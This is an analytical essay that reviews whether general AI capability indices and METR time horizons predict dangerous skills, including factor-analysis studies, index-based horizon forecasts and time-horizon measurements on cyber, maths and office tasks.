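Newer models partly fit the same description. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models from most generations, including recent ones, score higher on an index of software benchmarks than on the general index. They score lower on an index of maths benchmarks, but the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. This shrinking gap looks more like a result of what the developer worked on than a fixed limit of its models.

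METR's tasks are agentic, so a model that is better at agentic work than at other work should have a longer time horizon than other models of similar general ability. Such a model might also do well in a cyber range, which requires a long series of actions. If so, time horizons would predict results in cyber ranges better than they predict scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. Epoch's analysis doesn't settle this, because the seven benchmarks that account for most of the second component's weight include no hacking tests.

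### One factor or several

Other researchers have analysed very different collections of models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 and other models from 2020 to 2023. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger set of models and grouped the tests into four broad abilities in advance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of current models.

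| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of all variance, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variance |
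| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of all variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | 1 general, 6 specific | not given |

(The entries for Ilić and Gignac follow the summaries in Krakauer and *One Capability or Many?*, whose 96 "models" include the same model at different reasoning settings.)

The one-factor and three-factor results differ less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues called their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and reported an average correlation of 0.56 between the 27 tasks. By the inequality above, the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The rotated solution divides this large general component among the three factors, which correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. The three-factor model fitted poorly, as one might expect with 29 language models, several of which were different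 sizes of the same one.

Part of the general factor in the older studies comes from model size. Kearns found that the average correlation between his 19 tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for parameter count. He argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size and disappears in a statistical model that includes size explicitly. In that model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one factor accounting for 72%.

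Kearns's own results suggest that the dominant factor broke up mostly because the new model also converts scores from percentages to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When he made only this conversion and left size out, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. The same issue arises with cyber tests, because their pass rates are often close to 0% or 100%.

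Most developers of current commercial models do not publish parameter counts. *One Capability or Many?* found that release date plays the role of size among these models, and that also adjusting for training compute makes little difference.

Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. The general factor explained 92% of the variance on his five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs, such as models that reason at length before answering. He may be right, but with seven models in each group, a difference this large could well be due to chance.

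He also finds a trade-off between skills, but this finding is less convincing. When he removed the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average over all ten was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from general ability, gains in one skill come with losses in another. But the general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores, so the remainders must add up to about zero for every model. Five quantities that always add up to zero, with equal spreads, have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The average he found is therefore almost no evidence about trade-offs. A claim that hacking trades off against other skills would have the same problem if the general score included hacking tests.

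After the adjustment, competition mathematics scores still correlate with graduate-level science scores at 0.59, and school arithmetic scores with short coding problem scores at 0.53. These correlations suggest smaller groups of related skills within the general factor, although parallel analysis did not support a second factor.

Keeping only one factor may still discard information that helps with prediction. *One Capability or Many?* tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did. They reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where a benchmark's variance is 1. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. They did better than one factor with linear prediction methods, which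 worked best overall, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single general score therefore loses some predictive information, but in these data the loss is only about 4% of a benchmark's variance.

Hardy and colleagues used models' answers to individual questions to compare six factor structures. They preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect withheld answer, this structure would identify the correct one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. A structure with no general factor also reached 95%, but it fitted the correlations between benchmarks worse.

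After adjustment for noise and for who submitted each model, only one model in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed in the top 1% on the general factor, while about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there. The leaderboard contains many modified copies of a few base models, so this result may not apply to commercial systems. Still, safety testers care about the strongest models, and a general score may rank those much less reliably than its overall correlations suggest.

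All of these results depend on the choice of tests, because a factor can appear only if several tests in the table measure it. A four-axis version of the ECI from August 2026 uses a wider table that includes people as well as models. One axis cannot rank both, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while the reverse is true of many models. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Tests of hazardous chemistry and biology knowledge fall on the scientific axis, separate from long agentic tasks.

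This version also predicted left-out scores better than a single index did. But only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and the calculation gave different axes on different runs until the researchers added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as laypeople at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. The axes are therefore a plausible description of the data, but other descriptions might fit about as well.

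### Two explanations of the general factor

Epoch's post on "Claudiness" describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve individually. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

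Correlations between benchmarks look much the same whether AI systems gain general ability or learn each skill separately, so more factor analysis of the same kind is unlikely to show which is happening. Both have happened before. AlphaGo was better than any human at go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks.

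Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for over a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that people's test scores correlate because of one general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that scores could correlate simply because the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Applied to AI, Thomson's explanation would fall between Epoch's two worlds. Breaking into a web application and ordinary software work both require a model to read unfamiliar code, run commands and keep track of what it has tried. Training on software would then improve hacking even if no single ability explained performance on every task.

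Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if every improvement carried over to all tasks. Epoch acknowledges that developers might do this and still get a lot of generalisation between tasks.

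However, more recent evidence shows that at least some ability carries over to unfamiliar material. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode, a test of writing large programs, when they have to use obscure programming languages. These are still puzzles and programs, though, and Epoch considers it less clear how far ability generalises to tasks whose results are hard to check.

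The same article leaves the cause of the correlations open. One possible explanation it gives is that gains on the ECI depend largely on how much text models can handle while still reasoning coherently. If so, time horizons might measure the general factor almost directly, since longer tasks usually require an agent to keep track of more material.

The idea that different tasks draw on overlapping skills seems to fit the evidence best. It would explain why scores on benchmarks in different subjects correlate so strongly, why one developer's models can still be relatively better at agentic work, and why models can do well in programming languages that were rare in their training data. But none of the studies tests this explanation directly.

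### What each explanation predicts for a hazardous skill

Suppose a developer improves its models in many ways but never trains them to hack. In the deep world, their hacking ability rises anyway, and their time horizons predict it about as well as they do for other developers' models. In the contingent world, their hacking ability stays about the same while their horizons grow, so predictions based on horizons increasingly overestimate the danger. If skills overlap, their hacking improves by less than their horizons would predict, and mostly on tasks that resemble ordinary programming.

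Past correlations cannot show which of these would happen. If all developers had trained their models on hacking and general software work at about the same pace, the two abilities would correlate highly in either world. In the contingent world, that correlation would last only as long as developers kept the same priorities. If a company began to train its models intensively on hacking, perhaps for customers who defend networks, their cyber scores could rise sharply while their other abilities changed little, and their time horizons would then understate the danger.

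Residuals by developer would be more informative. If hacking depends on separate training, models from a company that neglects it should repeatedly score below what their general ability predicts, as Claude models did in maths. In the deep world, such gaps should be small and shouldn't persist across releases. The Cyber-ECI, which scores models only on cybersecurity benchmarks, makes this comparison possible.

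A developer can deliberately hold back a skill mainly by leaving the relevant material out of training or by training the model to refuse. In the deep world, leaving material out has limited effect, because a capable enough model can work out much of what it never saw. In the contingent world it works well, and someone who wanted the skill would have to teach it to the model. Refusals lower test scores in both worlds but don't necessarily remove the ability, and if the ability remains, better elicitation would raise the score again.

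*Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlate closely with general capability. Measures of weaponization risk had a significant negative correlation with capability. The paper treats these measures as safety metrics, so this most likely means that more capable models were more useful for making weapons and therefore scored as less safe. A general capability score therefore probably predicts what models know about dangerous subjects. This fits the deep world, but it would also happen in the contingent one, because hazardous chemistry overlaps with the ordinary chemistry that developers want their models to learn. The result is weaker evidence about skills that involve taking many actions, such as attacking a network.

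Other results suggest that training can push abilities in opposite directions. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at plain language modelling (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for general ability, models set up for chat-style instructions did much better on an instruction-following benchmark and worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The gain was very consistent when they resampled the questions, and the loss was less so. Both studies compared existing models rather than running experiments, so differences other than the training may explain the results. Still, the results make it plausible that a developer could lower one skill without lowering the rest, at least within the range that these benchmarks cover.

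If abilities are largely separate, a low hacking score may be accurate even for a model with a long time horizon, and the horizon is a poor guide to the danger. If one ability underlies both results, the low score is more likely to reflect refusals or weak elicitation, and the long horizon is a reason to retest the model with better tools.

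## Predicting horizons and agent scores from a general capability index

If a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index closely predicts its time horizon, the horizon is largely another measure of general capability, and it should predict hacking or AI research scores about as well as the index does. Several people have used such indices to forecast horizons before METR measured them. These forecasts test the link better than the fit to past data does, because they concern individual new models.

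### How the index works

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the model behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where *σ* is the same S-shaped function that METR uses, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

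Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the formula gives these models scores of 6%, 10%, 51% and 61%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ slightly more in capability than o3 and GPT-5 do, but their scores differ by only 4 points instead of 10, because the curve is flatter near 0%.

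The method estimates capability, difficulty and slope by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, for all models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

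The units are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Because Epoch fits all capabilities and difficulties jointly, a model's score can change when it adds results for other models, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

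### From index points to hours

There is a reason to expect a straight-line relationship between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026) used a similar statistical model to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks from AI results, and found that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. If a task that takes a human time *t* has difficulty *D* = *a* + *b* log *t*, then a model has a 50% chance on tasks where *C* = *D*, and its horizon *h* satisfies

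$$\log h=\frac{C-a}{b}$$

Each additional unit of capability therefore multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues tested this on the models in METR's original paper. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The result was an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounted for 85% of the variance in log-horizons. In minutes, their formula is

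$$h=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$$

Individual benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well. The median R² was 0.62 over the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, which resembles METR's tasks because it consists of real software fixes, had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. This was probably a chance result of having few models. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted horizons to scores on the same benchmark for 14 models and got an R² of 0.86.

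Applying the formula to capabilities that Ho and colleagues published shows how close it comes for particular models:

| Model | Estimated capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR, original suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

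Some of these models were probably among those used to fit the line, and the reasoning settings may not match METR's exactly. Even so, the formula gives Claude Opus 4 half its measured horizon. Its predictions are too low for both Claude models and too high for o3 and GPT-5, as one would expect if Claude models are relatively better at agentic work than at other things.

The formula also implies that a horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 units, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch AI says that a doubling corresponded to about five points when it launched the index. It also says that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, and with five points per doubling, horizons should double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

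The number of points per doubling may not be constant, though. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. If every doubling took the same number of points, the two percentages would be equal. Taken at face value, they imply that a doubling now takes about a third more points than before. Donahue's data suggest the opposite, because a curve on which a doubling takes fewer points at higher scores fits them slightly better than a straight line. That curve is worse at predicting models left out of the fit, so neither result is a strong reason to abandon the rule.

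The fit would be partly circular if the index included METR's horizons. It did not at launch, although Epoch was considering adding METR's results later. The index can only use benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so it could include success rates on METR's tasks but not horizons in minutes. Epoch had expanded the index to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, so the inputs need checking before anyone repeats the regression on a newer version. The index already overlaps indirectly with METR's tasks because it includes similar software and agentic benchmarks.

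### How the forecasts turned out

In December 2025 Epoch used the index to predict horizons for three new models. Mordi, who reported the predictions for the technology site Aigazine, gives an R² of 0.92 for the underlying fit. METR's measurements on TH1.1, as Donahue lists them, were rather different:

| Model | Predicted from the index | Measured by METR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
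| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |

The predictions were off by factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.9. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the longest horizon of the three models, but METR measured its horizon as the shortest. Predicting 3.5 hours for all three would have been closer for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, and equally wrong for GPT-5.2. So the index placed these models in roughly the right range but didn't help distinguish between them.

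METR's change of task suite in January 2026 explains little of the prediction error for Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the original suite was already 4.8 hours. Measurement error could explain more, since two of the three predictions are inside METR's intervals and the third is just outside.

A forecast from February 2026 shows how much a predicted horizon can depend on which benchmarks go into the index. To predict horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's framework and fitted the relationship between index score and horizon to eight models from 2025. Opus had only four usable scores at the time and Codex had three. They had just one test in common, on which Codex led by 65% to 63%. Opus still got a much longer predicted horizon, largely because of a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster distrusted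 this result and guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with an extensive set of results. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, look more difficult. The refitted index put Codex slightly ahead of Opus and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the longest horizon of the three, at 11 hours. METR later measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 for Codex. Adding Gemini's results had therefore changed the predicted order of Opus and Codex from right to wrong, although METR's intervals for the two models overlap.

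Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview relied on indices other than Epoch's. Anthropic had begun to publish its own version, which uses Epoch's method but adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, read the values off Anthropic's chart and fitted METR's horizons to them. The R² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99. Donahue used developers' reported scores for their own models and tried several curve shapes.

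| Forecast | R² for the 50% horizon | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | above 0.99 | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Donahue, straight line, 14 newer models | 0.977 | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Donahue, straight line, all 19 models | 0.946 | 15.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Donahue, quadratic curve, all 19 models | 0.959 | 27.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| METR's measurement | – | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

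METR's result for the 50% horizon can't distinguish between most of these forecasts, because the suite has so few very long tasks. Barry had warned of this and suggested the 80% horizon as the real test. His forecast for it was too high by a factor of about 1.8, while both of Donahue's straight-line forecasts were within 15% of METR's result. Donahue had advised readers to treat his 80% figures as rough, so their accuracy may be partly luck.

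The forecasts and the measurement may also concern different checkpoints (saved versions) of the model. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, while the forecasters used results that Anthropic published when it announced the model on 7 April. If the model improved in between, METR's figure is too low for the version Barry was predicting, and his error was smaller than it looks.

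Curves that fit past models better did not reliably forecast better. Of the curves Donahue fitted to all 19 models, a cubic had the highest R², at 0.978, but it predicted a 50% horizon of 7.7 hours, less than half of METR's lower bound. Donahue rejected the cubic as overfitted because it bent back down beyond the range of the data.

Part of the difficulty was that the indices were uncertain for such a capable model. Donahue quotes Anthropic's warning that few benchmarks are hard enough to calibrate Mythos Preview's score tightly. His scale also differs from Epoch's. GPT-5 scores 162 on his and 150 on Epoch's, and the horizon doubles about every 11 points on his instead of every five. Someone who applied Epoch's rule to his scores would expect horizons to grow about twice as fast as his data show.

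Even so, people now use indices in place of measurement at the top of METR's range. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam considers such figures badly misleading about real work, where companies' own records imply much shorter horizons. The figures also extrapolate well beyond the longest horizons that METR can measure reliably, so the index's fit to past horizons does little to rule out a large error.

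### Why a high R² leaves room for large errors

R² compares the errors of a prediction with the total spread of the data. The 19 models in Donahue's table have horizons from four minutes to 12 hours, a ratio of 180. Measured in doublings, their standard deviation *s* is about 2.4. The typical error of a prediction is then

$$\text{error in doublings}=s\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

Converting this back to factors gives:

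| R² | Typical error | Error exceeded about one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 3.5 |
| 0.92 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.5 |
| 0.946 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.1 |
| 0.99 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.4 |

Epoch's three misses in December are about what we should expect from an R² of 0.92. An error of a factor of 1.6 is small compared with the 180-fold growth in horizons over several years, but it can easily be larger than the real difference between two models released in the same month.

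The table assumes that a new model resembles the ones used to fit the line. Forecasters are usually interested in models that are more capable than any of those, so they have to extend the line beyond its data, where a slightly wrong slope matters more. That is one reason why Barry could miss by more than an R² of 0.99 would suggest. (His R² also refers to the 50% horizon, and his fit for the 80% horizon was less close.)

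Uncertainty in the index adds to the problem. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Even if the five-point rule were exact, the top of that interval would imply a horizon about 2.6 times as long as the bottom. Testing the model on more benchmarks would narrow the interval only if some were hard enough to be informative.

Release date alone predicts horizons almost as well as the index does. In Donahue's data, a linear fit on release date explains 93% of the variance in log-horizons, compared with 95% for the index. The typical error is a factor of about 1.6 with the date and 1.5 with the index. Adjusting for release date reduces the correlation between index and horizon from 0.97 to about 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.75. The index therefore probably contains some information about a model's horizon that its release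 date does not, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

This comparison somewhat understates the index's predictive value, because METR mostly tests frontier models, whose capabilities closely track their release dates. For a small, cheap model, the index score would predict the horizon much better than the release date would.

### Predicting agent scores

The same equation predicts scores on any benchmark in the index, including benchmarks for agents. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The actual scores were also used to estimate the capabilities, so these figures measure how well one number summarises known results. Predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse.

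Some of the prediction errors differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind for material that includes images.

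Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills include a case where a higher index and a longer horizon did not bring higher scores. Donahue reproduces results for three successive models on five tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, on Donahue's scale | 167.6 | 177.0 | 186.6 |
| METR 50% horizon | 4.9 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |
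| Speeding up a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by more than nine points and the horizon more than doubled, yet results got worse on three of the five tasks. The drop on the time series task was tiny, and some of the other drops might have disappeared with repeated runs. Mythos Preview then beat both earlier models on every task. The general trend therefore predicted the direction of change in all five scores over two releases, but in only two of them over one release. Developers have to judge a single release when they decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

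## Time horizons measured on cyber tasks and in other domains

General indices and time horizons use different units, so comparing them requires a fitted line. Several groups have avoided the need for one by applying METR's method to tasks outside its suite. Their results are also in hours of human work, so readers can check directly whether a model that can do 12-hour software tasks can also do 12-hour hacking tasks.

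Time horizons on hacking tasks could grow at the same rate as those on software tasks even if their lengths differ or a different model has the longest one. Growth rate, length and which model leads therefore each need separate evidence.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The usual calculation needs to know which tasks a model solved, but many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own suite, and looked for the horizon *h* that would produce the published score *s*:

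$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)\big)=s$$

Here *t* is the human time for each of the benchmark's *n* tasks, and the slope *β* is about 0.6 per doubling of task length. If every task takes people 30 minutes and a model solves 20% of them, the formula gives a horizon of about six minutes. With a slope of 0.3 it would give just over one minute, so a wrong slope can change the estimate a lot when the horizon is far from the typical task length. On METR's suite, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation and always within a factor of two.

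| Kind of task | 50% horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, programming | about 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website (OSWorld, WebArena) | about 50 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR's own suite, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled every four months, was in the middle of the first group.

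Computer use is the clearest case of horizons growing at a similar rate to those for software tasks while being much shorter. The fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or a lag of about two years by METR's estimate. Poor tools may explain part of it, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text instead of a screenshot. An attack that required an agent to use graphical programs could therefore have been far beyond a model whose software horizon suggested it could succeed.

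The method did not work well for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video takes few more steps to answer than a question about one minute. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with known amounts of relevant footage. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero.

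METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Some dangerous capability evaluations might fall below this threshold. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, for example, the questions that take experts longest may not be the ones models get wrong.

None of the nine benchmarks tests a dangerous skill directly. METR listed two that do, CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA, as possible future experiments. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, and ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols. METR also warned that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. If so, the growth rates are similar partly because of which benchmarks researchers chose to build.

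### Mathematics and office work

Growth rates differ more in some later studies. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a public collection of maths puzzles solved by writing programs. The longest horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, with a doubling time of about 75 days. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times from 246 days for maths and science to 387 days for language and reasoning. These estimates are noisy, and the paper groups software and cyber tasks together, so it can't show whether their doubling times differ.

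METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. Its horizon on Project Euler puzzles must be below 4.3 hours, about a third of that, because GPT-5.4 set a new record of 4.3 hours when it came out a month later. But the 90% interval for Opus 4.6 on the puzzles runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours, which overlaps METR's wide interval for software. Only three or four of the 50 puzzles with human times take people longer than the best models' horizons.

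*BRIDGE*, which uses AI results to infer how long tasks take humans, estimated a frontier time horizon of about two hours in February 2026, or 40 minutes at 80% success, doubling about every six months. By then, METR had measured a horizon of more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The two estimates cover different sets of models and tasks, but the gap would be hard to explain if a time horizon were a property of the model alone.

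Horizons can also be much longer. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* describes an MIT study of about 3,000 text-based work tasks, with 17,000 evaluations by people who do those jobs. By the third quarter of 2025, frontier models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a week and 70% of the time on tasks that take an hour. With a 40-hour week, these rates imply a slope of about 0.16 per doubling of task length, which is below METR's cut-off of 0.25. On such a flat curve, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% would multiply the horizon by about 2.4. A one-week horizon for office work is therefore poor evidence that models are better at office work than at software, where their horizons were a few hours at the time.

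### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber horizons

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports time horizons on what AISI calls its narrow cyber suite. The suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Over a third of the task lengths come from timing experts as they did the tasks, and the rest are expert estimates.

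AISI reports the horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write). Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also mentions areas in which performance doubles every eight months.

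AISI then ran the same calculation on METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from late 2024 onwards, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is a much better comparison than one between published headline figures, because the success rate and the period match. The difference between this and the 4.7 months for cyber tasks is within the uncertainty, since AISI's cyber estimate varied between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it dropped one model at a time. If the difference were real, software horizons would grow about 1.5 times as much as cyber horizons over two years, which is small next to growth of 30-fold or more in each.

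Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both of AISI's trends. The suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite where either model would start to fail.

Mythos Preview did not stand out as much on METR's tasks. AISI calculates that adding it to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. A single model can't change a trend very much, but such a small shift suggests that Mythos Preview was at most modestly above METR's trend, while it was far above AISI's. A prediction of its hacking ability based on its 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would probably have been too low. However, the two organisations may have tested different versions. METR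 used an early one, and AISI's latest results come from a newer checkpoint that did better on cyber tests than the one AISI tested before.

Until then, cyber and software horizons had grown at similar rates for over a year, which supports using one trend to forecast the other, at least over short periods. But forecasters would most want to foresee sudden rises like the one with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI does not know whether that rise is a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

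### From a hobby project to the Lyptus study

Peters, a software engineer, measured the first cyber time horizons in his spare time and at his own expense for *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). He combined five sets of tasks, ranging from single terminal commands to competition challenges that took the fastest team 25 hours. He found that horizons doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

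Peters compared his six-minute cyber horizon with a software horizon of about 60 minutes from METR's paper. The gap is larger when the models compared are the same age. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models he tested, had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's original suite, about 16 times as long as the cyber horizon.

Real differences between the tasks could explain some of this. Peters suggests that hacking requires long exploration with little feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an attack, whereas a programmer can usually debug a mistake. But he thought the human completion times could account for a large part of it. For the hardest tasks he used "first blood" times, which record how long the first team in a competition took to find the answer. Elite teams racing each other are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. He estimated most of the other times with help from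 an AI model, often using the competition times as a reference.

Each model also had only one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times. The small o4-mini slightly outperformed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to chance.

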